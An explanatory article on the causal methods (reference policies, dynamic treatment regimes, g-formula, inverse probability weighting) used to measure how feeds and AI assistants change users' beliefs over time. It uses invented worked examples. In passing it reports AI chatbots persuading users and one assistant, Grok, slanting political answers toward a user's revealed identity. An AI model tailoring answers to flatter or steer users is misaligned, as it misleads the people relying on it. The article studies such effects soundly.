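# Measuring how recommenders and AI assistants change their users' beliefs and preferences over time

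## What it means for a system to change its users over time

A recommender system is software that selects which few of many existing items a person sees next, such as the posts at the top of a social media feed or the video that plays when the last one ends. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to whatever the user types. Many people use both every day. What they see depends partly on what they did on earlier visits, and it may affect what they do next time. Researchers in computer science, political science and psychology want to know how this repeated contact affects people, for instance whether a year of using a feed makes someone more hostile to the other political party, or whether a month of talking to a chatbot changes whom they prefer to confide in.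 Single encounters are fairly easy to study, but long exposure is much harder, first because it is difficult to define exactly what is supposed to have changed.

### Beliefs, preferences and clicks

A belief is what a person takes to be true. Beliefs come in degrees, and many formal models represent confidence in a claim as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Someone who comes away from a feed more confident that burglary is rising has a changed belief. A preference concerns value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison in which a person ranks one thing above another. Someone who would now rather take a quarrel to a chatbot than to a sister has a changed preference. The meaning of "attitude" varies. In most surveys it means an overall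 verdict, for or against, on a group, a politician or a proposal, which is close to a preference, but social psychologists have traditionally used the word for beliefs too.

Beliefs and preferences can change separately, so it is useful to measure both. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked nearly 1,900 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human and with an AI, and asked separately which they would choose. On average, people expected more emotional support from the human and less judgment from the AI, and both expectations predicted their choice. A person who grew more worried about being judged could therefore come to prefer the AI without thinking it any more supportive than before.

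Companies record behaviour, which is distinct from beliefs and preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to any mental state. Economists have largely not gone that far, but platforms that rank posts by predicted clicks and viewing time do something close to it in practice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl.

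Studies have found gaps between what users say they want and what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed, and asked the users about each tweet. The algorithm ranked by expected engagement, yet users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of readers, the declared interests included the category they clicked most, but randomly shuffled profiles would have matched 62% of the time. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which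 young adults divided a fixed number of coins among the kinds of post they wanted to see, and also scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts. Some engaged with low-quality news to which they had given one coin or none.

A rise in clicks on angry posts is weak evidence that a user has become angrier or wants more anger. The same caution applies to assistants. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and goes to the upmarket shop it suggests. One trip is only behaviour, but if the newcomer still shops there months later and reasons as though it were obviously the right place, the suggestion has become part of what they believe. On this account, persistence separates a lasting belief from one-off reliance.

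### Comparing one system with another

Measuring a system's effect means comparing it with an alternative. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next output, given the history so far. A video feed's policy might be to show the clips a person is most likely to watch to the end, based on everything they have watched. An assistant's policy is the language model together with its instructions and settings; *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) includes the governing prompt, the model's fine-tuning and the degree of randomness in its replies. The *reference policy* is the alternative, which might be a feed that lists the newest posts first, an assistant without memory, or no assistant at all. Whether a system looks harmful can depend on which reference policy it is compared with.

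A woman who watches short videos every evening would have some level of worry about crime in June if her feed had ranked clips by predicted viewing time, and some level, possibly the same, if it had listed them newest first. Statisticians call these two levels her *potential outcomes*. A man who discusses family troubles with an assistant also has two potential outcomes: how inclined he would be in June to call his brother if the assistant had remembered their earlier conversations, and how inclined he would be if it had started afresh each time. The effect on either person is the difference between their two outcomes. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person experiences only one of the two conditions, so researchers use averages instead. If Y(π) is a person's outcome under policy π and Y(π′) is their outcome under the reference policy, the average effect is E[Y(π) − Y(π′)],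 where E is the mean over people. When the two policies have run over many interactions, this difference is called the *cumulative effect*.

Comparing people who saw a lot of something with people who saw little does not isolate its effect when there is *confounding*, meaning that whatever led some people to see more also affects the outcome. The woman may see crime clips every night because a break-in next door had already frightened her. This problem is built into feed records. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that a recommender uses its earlier estimate of an item's appeal to choose what to show, where and to whom, so a click rate reflects both the item's appeal and its exposure. Heavy users of assistants may be lonelier than light users because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Over months their loneliness changes, partly because of the chatbot,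 and ordinary statistical adjustment then cannot correct for the confounding.

*Randomisation* deals with the simple version. If a platform randomly assigns each user either a ranked feed or a newest-first one, frightened people land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a later difference in fear between large groups is hard to attribute to anything except the feed. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a two-week experiment on the same principle with 625 American ChatGPT users, using going without AI as the reference condition. Going without AI reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, but everyone in the experiment had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the finding may not carry over to people who would have refused.

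Studies use different scales, so researchers compare effects by dividing each one by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person. Milli and colleagues found that readers felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm than after reading the newest-first tweets. For an assistant, suppose people rate their willingness to confide in it from 1 to 7, with an SD of 1.5 points. A rise of 0.15 points is then 0.10 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve past about 4% of the other people.

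### The feedback loop

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give a compact description of how a feed and its user act on each other. The feed presents a slate, meaning a short list of items. The user picks one. The user's internal state, which includes preferences, shifts a little in response to the slate. The policy then takes the whole record of slates and picks, now one step longer, and produces the next slate. As a chain:

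history → slate → pick, and a slightly changed user → longer history → next slate

A recommender system records users' choices, not their preferences, and many recommendation algorithms assume that those preferences don't change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which users' tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends. In this model, algorithms that experimented less and relied more on what already seemed to work could polarise users' tastes. Because the model assumes the drift, the result shows that polarisation is possible, but not how strongly real people's tastes drift.

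An assistant has a similar feedback loop, which runs at two speeds. The faster loop runs within a conversation, where each reply depends on everything said so far. Fresh and Shin imagine a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist defuses the rudeness within a few turns, while the troll responds with an insult and the exchange escalates. The chatbot's policy is the same in both cases, but the conversations are entirely different because each person writes half of their own. Randomizing which chatbot a person gets therefore doesn't randomize what the two end up saying.

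The slow loop runs between conversations, through the chatbot's memory. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Anthropic extended Claude's memory feature to non-paying users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. In one of the three conditions, the researchers generated a running summary of each participant's sessions at the end of each day and added it to the chatbot's instructions for the next day, so what someone disclosed on Monday could shape the advice on Tuesday.

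What a user reveals can strongly affect an assistant's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 staged conversations in which an invented user revealed a political identity in small talk and then asked a political question. One assistant, Grok, adapted its answers to the user's politics even on topics, such as gun control, on which the user had revealed no view.

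Users' decisions about whether to come back are also part of the feedback loop. In two of their experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose the AI in future, including those who had asked for a human. Each return visit adds to the user's history and gives the policy another chance to affect the user in the same way.

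The main difference between recommenders and AI assistants is that recommenders select existing items, while assistants write new replies. Thousands of people may see the same recommended video, so researchers can compare those who saw it with those who did not. An assistant's reply may be unique, and may answer an objection the user raised a minute ago. Assistants can therefore adapt more to each user, but researchers have very few people who received the same reply to study.

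### Why one exposure does not give the total

Suppose that each week with some system pushes a belief by 0.05 SD, in the same direction every time. How far has it moved after a year? The weekly figure alone cannot answer this, because everything turns on how much of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. Call the surviving share r. After n weeks the total is

0.05 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹),

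which for r below 1 levels off at 0.05 / (1 − r). If half survives, the total creeps from 0.05 to 0.075 to 0.0875 and never passes 0.10 SD. If everything survives, it reaches 2.6 SD in 52 weeks.

| Share surviving each week | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

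An experiment that measures people once, right after a week of use, can only produce the first column, where all four rows agree. Even a month-long study could hardly distinguish the 98% row from the 100% row, though they are almost a full SD apart by the end of the year. Effects this small are also hard to detect. By the usual formula, detecting 0.05 SD with 80% probability takes about 6,300 people in each of two groups; Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 per condition, to detect 0.30 SD. The 90% row isn't absurd, but the bottom row is hard to believe for most outcomes, since it would move an average person past more than 99% of the original population.

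Evidence on how long persuasive effects last is patchy, and most of it concerns single conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that about 14% of the AI's initial persuasive effect remained when participants were contacted again in September 2026. The long-run effect depends on whether that remainder also fades. If an AI shifted users by 0.05 SD each week and 14% of each shift were permanent, the total after a year would be about 0.36 SD. If the remainder also fades, the total levels off. Persistence probably varies with the content too. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most effects of talking to an AI about politics had gone by the follow-up, but one version of the conversation had a durable effect on how far apart people stood on the issues. Repetition may also have effects that a single exposure does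 not. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites many years of studies in which repetition strongly affected audiences' perceptions, along with newer long-term research that supports a lasting influence of media on attitudes.

The arithmetic also assumes that the system's push is as strong in the fiftieth week as in the first. People may get used to the system (habituation). If each push were 10% weaker than the one before, the total would stop near 0.5 SD instead of reaching 2.6, even if no effect faded. People may also notice the push and resist it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning helped protect participants who read it before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. In an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*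 (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Both results come from single conversations in which the experimenter supplied the warning, so they are little evidence of whether users grow wary by themselves by the fiftieth session. The push could also strengthen as the policy learns more about the person or as the person comes to trust the system.

To find out how far a system shifts its users, relative to a given reference and over a given period, researchers have to follow people for longer or reconstruct the long-run change from records. The size of a shift does not determine whether the system has wronged its users. A listener who finds a new favourite album through a music recommender has changed too, and few would call that an injury. Carroll and colleagues observe that anyone who chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, some influence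 on its users.

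## Defining the effect of a system that responds to its user

"The effect of the assistant" can mean at least seven different things. Suppose a researcher asks whether a rude political chatbot lowers people's trust in democratic institutions. She might mean the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot, its first message, the instructions it runs on, a single insult halfway through the conversation, one whole conversation compared with another, rudeness itself, or the number of rude turns a person receives. Fresh and Shin define each of these as a separate causal quantity, and an ordinary randomised trial measures only some of them.

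### Seven effects of one chatbot

| Effect of | What differs | Does a randomised trial identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Which chatbot a person is sent to | Yes |
| Opening message | The chatbot's first line | Yes, if the researcher randomises that line |
| Policy | The whole rule for producing replies | Yes, if the researcher randomises the rule and it stays fixed |
| Single message | One reply, after the same history | Only if the researcher randomises replies mid-conversation |
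| Whole conversation | The full transcript | No |
| Feature | Rudeness, with all else equal | Not without further assumptions |
| Dose | The amount of rudeness over the conversation | Not without further assumptions |

Each effect is a difference between average potential outcomes. The assignment effect, for example, is E[Y(z) − Y(z′)], where z and z′ are the two conditions. Statisticians also call it the *intention-to-treat* effect, because it compares people by the condition the researcher intended for them, whatever happened afterwards.

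Fresh and Shin's example of a therapist and a troll who both get the rude chatbot shows how much the effect of assignment can differ from the effect of what people actually said. In a version with invented numbers, half the participants are therapists, who score 70 out of 100 on trust in institutions after a civil conversation, and half are trolls, who score 40. A hostile conversation lowers anyone's score by 10. The civil chatbot has civil conversations with everyone, but the rude one has hostile conversations only with the trolls, because the therapists calm it down.

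The civil group then averages 55 and the rude group averages 50, so the assignment effect is −5, which the randomised trial estimates correctly. But a researcher who reads the transcripts and compares the hostile conversations in the rude group with the civil ones finds average scores of 30 and 70. This 40-point gap is four times the true effect of a hostile conversation, because most of it existed before the conversations began.

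Assignment to the rude chatbot turned half the conversations hostile, so dividing its effect of −5 by one half gives −10, the true effect of a hostile conversation. This is called an instrumental-variable estimate, and it applies only to people like the trolls, whose conversations the assignment changed. Fresh and Shin doubt that its assumptions often hold for conversations. One assumption is that the rude chatbot affects trust only through hostility, but it may also change how long people talk and how emotional they get. Another is that it pushes everyone's conversation in the same direction, if at all, but some people respond to rudeness by becoming conspicuously friendly.

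Anyone deciding which assistant to release needs to know the policy effect. Randomising the policy identifies this effect, as long as each policy stays the same throughout the trial. Fresh and Shin describe a chatbot that learns from early participants which arguments work on people who distrust elections, then uses those arguments on later participants. The later participants face a different policy, so the trial no longer measures the effect of a single policy. This is a serious problem in trials that last months, because companies keep updating their models. An assistant's memory of the same user is less of a problem, because researchers can treat that user's past conversations as part of the history that a fixed policy responds to.

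A policy effect also averages over very different conversations and combines the effects of many features. Instructing a chatbot to be civil might make it seem more expert and keep people talking longer, so a rise in trust would not show that civility was the cause.

The effect of a single message is the difference in outcomes between two possible replies to the same conversation history. The history matters because identical words may not be the same treatment in different conversations. "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies. Holding the history fixed avoids much of this problem, but nearly every history is unique, so there are usually no other users with the same history to compare. Researchers can instead group similar histories, say into low, medium and high civility, and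 average the effect over the groups. That average depends on how common each kind of history is. If an insult does damage in polite conversations but not in hostile ones, its average effect will be larger in a population where more conversations are polite.

Fresh and Shin also argue that people with identical transcripts may still not be comparable, because a hidden trait such as political sophistication could affect both the next message and the outcome. This seems too pessimistic for chatbots. A language model's reply depends on the text it receives plus some randomness, so a trait that leaves no trace in that text cannot influence the reply. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, makes the more general point that an unmeasured characteristic causes no problem if it influences the choice of treatment only through information the researcher has. The problem returns when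 the researcher has less information than the model had, for example because the data omit stored memories the model used, or because the researcher has reduced the transcripts to three levels of civility.

The last three effects are even harder to measure. Comparing whole conversations would require people to end up in them as if by chance, and the therapist and the troll did not. Measuring the effect of a feature requires separating it from everything that comes with it. Even randomising opening lines doesn't achieve this, because rude lines may also be more emotional or sound less expert. A dose adds up a feature over many turns, such as the number of rude replies or the share of empathetic ones, so the same problem arises at each turn. A larger dose may also not always have an effect in the same direction. For example, trust could rise with empathy until the empathy starts to seem forced,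 and then fall.

A dose effect is easy to confuse with a cumulative effect. A cumulative effect is a policy effect, so a long enough trial can identify it. Randomising people between two chatbots would not establish that each extra hour with a chatbot makes people lonelier, because that is a claim about dose.

### Treatments that respond to the patient

Epidemiologists met the same difficulty decades earlier when studying factory workers. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to substances in the factory. If past exposure caused the poor health, health is both a result of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), James Robins showed that in that case, standard analyses, which relate deaths to total exposure, may underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for who left.

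He treated the records as if they came from a randomised trial in which the column listing each worker's protocol was missing. Applied to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, the method showed increases in deaths overall and in deaths from lung cancer that standard methods had missed. Someone who finds a video feed so upsetting that they stay away for a week is much like the worker who leaves, because their distress comes from past exposure and reduces future exposure.

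Robins's work grew into a theory of treatments that depend on how the patient is doing. Murphy defines a *dynamic treatment regime* as a list of decision rules, one per time interval, for adjusting treatment to a person's changing state. Her example is Fast Track, a programme for young children at risk of conduct disorders. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, with low scores meaning greater need. Families scoring 8 or less got 16 home visits in the next semester, those scoring 9 to 16 got 8, and the rest got 4. The team feared that too many visits would make families dependent or stigmatise them, so it did not give every family 16.

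The history H_t is everything recorded before decision t. The decision rule d_t turns that history into a treatment, d_t(H_t). A regime d is a sequence of rules, one for each decision, and Y(d) is the outcome a person would have if those rules governed every decision. The *value* of the regime is E[Y(d)], the average outcome if the regime were applied to everyone in the population.

This d is the same kind of object as the policy π. A ranking algorithm is a dynamic treatment regime whose treatments are posts, and an assistant is one whose treatments are replies. Fresh and Shin's definition requires only that the rule exists, not that anyone can write it down. The rule can also give different outputs for the same history. With a language model, the history usually determines only the probability of each reply.

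A *static* regime ignores how the person responds. The Fast Track rule is dynamic, but it would be static if it set eight home visits every semester whatever the score. In *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014), Richardson and Rotnitzky count four static and four dynamic regimes even in a simple case, where HIV patients either get or do not get a drug at two points in time, with one high-or-low blood count in between. With a yes-or-no decision every month for five years, there are more than a billion billion static regimes alone. Miguel Hernán and Robins conclude in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) that a treatment that varies over time has no single effect, so an effect can be defined only for a stated pair of regimes.

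Even a newest-first feed is slightly dynamic, because users change what it shows by following new accounts. A feed that showed everyone the same list would be fully static.

### Choosing the best regime and judging a given one

Much of the theory is about finding the regime with the highest value. The usual method, *backward induction*, starts from the last decision. For example, a feed might show one clip on Monday and one on Tuesday, each about either crime or cookery, and record whether the user finished Monday's clip. During a trial period, a coin toss decides each clip's topic. The following averages, which are invented, are for total minutes of use and for worry about crime, measured on Wednesday on a scale from 0 to 100.

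| Monday's clip | Finished it? | If Tuesday's clip is crime | If Tuesday's clip is cookery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Yes (60% of users) | 50 minutes, worry 60 | 30 minutes, worry 50 |
| Crime | No (40%) | 10 minutes, worry 55 | 20 minutes, worry 45 |
| Cookery | Yes (50%) | 30 minutes, worry 46 | 40 minutes, worry 40 |
| Cookery | No (50%) | 20 minutes, worry 50 | 10 minutes, worry 44 |

Suppose the platform wants as many minutes as possible.

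1. Take Tuesday first, and pick the better clip for each of the four possible histories. After a finished crime clip that is more crime (50 minutes), and after an abandoned one it is cookery (20). After a finished cookery clip it is more cookery (40), and after an abandoned one it is crime (20).
2. Now take Monday, assuming that Tuesday's choice will be the best one. Starting with crime gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 minutes. Starting with cookery gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 minutes. The feed should start with crime.

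The best regime is therefore dynamic. It shows crime on Monday, then crime again to users who finished it and cookery to those who did not. The same method solves longer problems one stage at a time. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) describes the method as replacing one large problem with a sequence of simpler ones.

Real platforms have far too many possible histories for a table like this. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) cites leaks and official announcements suggesting that many social networks build their recommenders to maximise engagement. A feed trained for long-term engagement is a regime optimised for that one outcome, so an auditor who wants to know what the feed does to beliefs needs the value of the same regime on a different outcome.

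In the example, the auditor keeps the platform's rule but measures worry instead of minutes. The 60% who finish Monday's crime clip get another one and end up with a worry level of 60. The other 40% get cookery and end up at 45, so the rule's value is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 45 = 54. This is a simple case of Robins's g-formula, one of several ways to estimate a regime's value from data. The calculation used only the two of the table's eight cells that the platform's rule leads to, whereas finding the best rule took all eight.

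*Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (2021) defines the value of a given policy by following that policy's choices through the later stages, and treats the search for the best choice at each stage as a separate problem. Auditors mostly need the value of a given policy, because they are judging a feed that already exists. They would need the search only if they wanted to recommend a better feed.

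Researchers cannot infer a regime's effect on beliefs from how engaging it is. Showing everyone crime on both days would produce more worry than the platform's rule (58 versus 54) but less use (34 minutes versus 38).

### Compared with what?

The same table supplies three reference policies against which to judge the value of 54.

| Reference policy | Average worry | Effect of the platform's rule |
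|---|---|---|
| Cookery on both days | 42 | +12 |
| A coin toss each day | 49 | +5 |
| Crime on both days | 58 | −4 |

Whether the platform's rule raises or lowers worry therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with. More data could not settle which of the three numbers is *the* effect, because each is the answer to a different question. The table also cannot show the effect of having the feed at all, since everyone in the table watched the clips.

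For feeds, the most common reference is a newest-first list of posts from accounts the user follows. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses X's "Following" feed as this reference to measure how much more of a given kind of content the "For You" feed shows. Such audits measure what a feed shows rather than what its users come to believe, but they also need a reference. In this audit, the reference may not be entirely separate from the system under study, because each test account browsed both feeds and what it engaged with on one could have altered what the platform showed it on the other.

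"Chronological" does not always mean the same thing either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed from data that do not record who follows whom, so it counts a user as following any account they engaged with in the previous period. The model groups posts by period and ignores their exact order, so each followed account gets attention in proportion to how much it posts. A random feed works the same way but draws on all accounts. Neither feed is neutral, because both favour people who post a lot.

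Researchers can also compare a system with its own earlier behavior. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) tracked how often TikTok showed automated accounts clips that matched their assigned interests. It compared this rate with two baselines, each account's own rate before the feed began adapting to it and a rate held constant across runs. The share of matching clips quickly rose above both, which makes the finding more robust than a comparison with either one alone.

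Cen, Madry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, choose their baseline on moral grounds. They use the content that a user has agreed to see, which might be the newest-first list, and their auditor tests whether the platform's filtering sways the user much more than that content would. The result therefore depends on what counts as consent. If opening an account counts as agreeing to the ranked feed, the ranked feed becomes its own baseline and its effect is zero by definition. Some simulation studies use a different baseline, the way preferences would have drifted "naturally" without the system.

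An effect can also be measured against the present system. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026), which studies sequences of treatment decisions, represents the treatment people would get without any intervention as its own regime. A platform's existing users are already under that regime, so their average outcome gives its value. But an effect measured against a running system depends on everything else the system does. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, shows this for phone prompts that become less effective when sent close together. Suppose a prompt adds 1 point on its own and loses half a point for each neighbouring prompt. One more prompt then adds 0.8 points on average if the app sends prompts at 20% of opportunities, but only 0.2 if it sends them at 80%.

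A developer would naturally compare a new assistant with the previous model, but this can hide an effect that both models share. If the old model moved a belief by 0.30 SD relative to having no assistant, and the new one moves it by 0.32 SD, comparing the two shows a difference of only 0.02 SD. The developer needs that difference to decide whether to release the new model, but finding out whether assistants affect the belief requires a comparison with no assistant. A study also has to define "no assistant", because a person without one may turn to a search engine, a friend or nobody at all. Taking the assistant away from one person is also different from taking it away from everyone that person talks to.

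Studies would avoid much of the confusion if they reported each policy's value as well as the difference between two policies. Readers could then subtract the value of whichever reference policy they cared about, as long as the values refer to the same population, outcome and dates.

### Over how long?

The dates are part of the definition because an effect can grow, fade or change sign. Qian distinguishes the short-term effect of a prompt to exercise, such as on the number of steps in the next half hour, from its effect on habits by the end of a trial. In HeartSteps, a trial of prompts to be more active, early prompts had a larger effect on the final outcome than later ones, although their effect had to last longer. Measuring only the half hour after each prompt could not have shown this.

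Over a longer period, the effect also depends on whether the user chooses to keep using the system. In another of Qian's examples, a treatment helps directly but makes the person less likely to be available for the next one, so its total effect is smaller than its immediate effect. Similarly, an infuriating post could harden someone's view of the other party that evening but keep them off the app for the following week. Its effect over a month includes the effect of missing what they would have seen that week, which could leave them less hostile than a duller post would have.

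## Estimating cumulative effects under feedback: the g-methods

If a platform randomly assigns users to one of two feeds for a year, comparing the two groups is enough to estimate the cumulative effect. But most of the data researchers have comes from logs of what the system showed and what each user did next, perhaps with a survey at the end. The system chose each output partly because of how the user had responded to earlier ones. A user's interest in a topic is a *time-varying confounder*, because it changes over time and affects both what the feed shows next and what the user ends up believing. It is also one of the routes by which earlier posts changed that belief.

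Robins encountered the same difficulty in the records of factory workers, and it also arises in medicine. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) gives the example of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. A patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, predicted both whether the patient would start the drug and whether they would survive. The drug also affected later counts.

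Robins developed a family of estimators for such data, called the *g-methods* (g for "generalised"). An example small enough to work out by hand shows how they differ from ordinary regression.

### A feed that decides twice

A hypothetical video feed has 1,000 users and includes some clips slanted to make the local tap water look unsafe. On Monday the feed shows one of these clips to a random half of the users. By Tuesday, 60% of those who saw the clip and 20% of those who did not have become interested in water safety, which the feed records from their searches. On Wednesday it shows a second slanted clip to interested users with probability 0.8 and to everyone else with probability 0.2. On Friday the users report in a survey how sure they are, from 0 to 100, that the water is unsafe.

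Write A₀ = 1 if a user saw Monday's clip, L = 1 if the user became interested, and A₁ = 1 if the user saw Wednesday's clip, with 0 otherwise. The average belief on Friday is

50 + 2A₀ + 10L + 3A₁.

Interest has the largest coefficient, perhaps because interested people read more about the subject. There are no hidden causes, and the numbers of users match the probabilities exactly.

| Monday's clip | Interested | Wednesday's clip | Users | Average belief |
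|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 240 | 65 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60 | 62 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40 | 55 |
| Yes | No | No | 160 | 52 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 80 | 63 |
| No | Yes | No | 20 | 60 |
| No | No | Yes | 80 | 53 |
| No | No | No | 320 | 50 |

A researcher wants to compare a policy that always shows both clips with one that never shows either. The simplest approach is to compare the 280 users who saw both clips, whose average belief is 63.6, with the 340 who saw neither, whose average is 50.6. The difference is 13.0 points.

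That is too large, because the feed was more likely to show the second clip to people who were already interested. Of the users who saw both clips, 86% were interested, but only 60% of all users would have been if everyone had seen both. Of the users who saw neither, 6% were interested, but 20% of all users would have been if nobody had seen either.

The usual remedy is a regression that adjusts for interest by comparing users with the same level of interest. Here the regression recovers the formula for belief exactly, with 2 points for the first clip and 3 for the second, so it estimates an effect of 5 points. This estimate is too low because the regression holds interest fixed, which leaves out the belief the first clip added by making people interested. The clip raised the share of interested users from 20% to 60%, and interest adds 10 points, so it raised average belief by another 0.4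 × 10 = 4 points. The true effect is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 points.

The figure of 5 measures how much the clips would change beliefs if they could not make anyone interested. An auditor of the feed would rarely want to know that, since the first clip's main effect may be to make people interested.

### Two ways to get nine points

The g-formula lets interest take whatever value it would have under each policy, instead of holding it fixed.

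1. Among users who saw both clips, the average belief is 65 for the interested and 55 for the rest.
2. Among everyone who saw the first clip, whatever happened on Wednesday, 60% became interested. The average under "always shown" is therefore 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 55 = 61.
3. Among users who saw neither clip, the averages are 60 and 50. Without the first clip 20% became interested, so the average under "never shown" is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52.

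The difference is 61 − 52 = 9. The raw comparison went wrong at the second step because it took the share of interested users from the people the feed had selected for a second clip.

*Inverse probability weighting* also gives the same two averages. It weights each user by 1 divided by the probability of the sequence of clips they got. An interested user who saw both clips had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of seeing them, so their weight is 2.5. For an uninterested user who saw both, the probability was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the weight is 10.

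| Clips seen | Interested | Users | Weight | Users × weight | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 240 | 2.5 | 600 | 65 |
| Both | No | 40 | 10 | 400 | 55 |
| Neither | Yes | 20 | 10 | 200 | 60 |
| Neither | No | 320 | 2.5 | 800 | 50 |

The weighted averages are (600 × 65 + 400 × 55) / 1,000 = 61 and (200 × 60 + 800 × 50) / 1,000 = 52. Robins and colleagues describe a user's weight as the number of copies of that user. An uninterested user who saw both clips counts ten times, to represent similar users to whom the feed showed something else. In the population of copies, whether a user sees the second clip no longer depends on interest, so a simple comparison of averages gives the right answer.

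Both methods can also estimate the value of a dynamic rule. Suppose a feed showed the first clip to everyone and the second only to interested users. Sixty percent of users would see both clips and end up at 65, and the other 40% would see only the first and end up at 52. The rule's value is the average across all users, 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 52 = 59.8, which is 7.8 points more than never showing the clips. The platform never ran this rule, but the log contains 400 users whose clips happened to match it.

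All 400 users who match the dynamic rule have a weight of 2.5, because the rule mostly does what the feed was already likely to do. Under "always shown", 40 of the 280 matching users carry 40% of the total weight. With the random variation in real data, the estimate for the dynamic rule would therefore be more precise.

### A hidden trait makes adjustment worse

So far the regression's only error has been to leave out part of the effect. It has a second bias if something unrecorded affects both interest and belief. Suppose half the users are anxious people. After the first clip, 90% of anxious users and 30% of calm ones become interested. Without the clip, 40% of anxious users and no calm ones do. The overall shares are still 60% with the clip and 20% without it. Suppose too that anxiety adds 8 points to a user's belief, and that the starting level is 46 instead of 50, so that the two policies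 still have average beliefs of 61 and 52. As before, the feed responds only to interest, and it has no information about anxiety.

A regression on the clips and interest now gives 0 points for the first clip and 3 for the second. It misses 6 of the 9 points and makes the first clip look harmless.

The extra error arises because the regression compares users who saw the first clip with a more anxious group who did not. Among interested users, 75% of those who saw the clip are anxious, compared with 100% of those who did not, because only anxious people became interested without it. Among uninterested users, the figures are 12.5% and 37.5%. Both gaps are 25 percentage points, which corresponds to a 2-point difference in belief, exactly enough to cancel the first clip's direct effect in the estimate.

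Statisticians call this *collider bias*. Interest is a collider because the clip and anxiety both affect it. Holding interest fixed makes the clip and anxiety correlated, even though a coin toss decided who saw the clip.

The g-formula still works when the population includes anxious people. Among users who saw both clips, the average belief is 67 for the interested and 52 for the rest, so the formula gives 0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 52 = 61. Among users who saw neither, the averages are 64 and 49, so it gives 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 49 = 52. The researcher does not need to measure anxiety, because anxiety affected what the feed showed only through interest, which is in the log.

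Collider bias can also create an effect where none exists. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary trial with 32,000 HIV patients. Doctors can give a treatment at two different times, and it has no effect on anyone's final health. An unadjusted comparison of patients treated twice with patients never treated shows a difference of −13.3 points. The same comparison gives −8 within both the high-CD4 and the low-CD4 group, while the g-methods all give zero.

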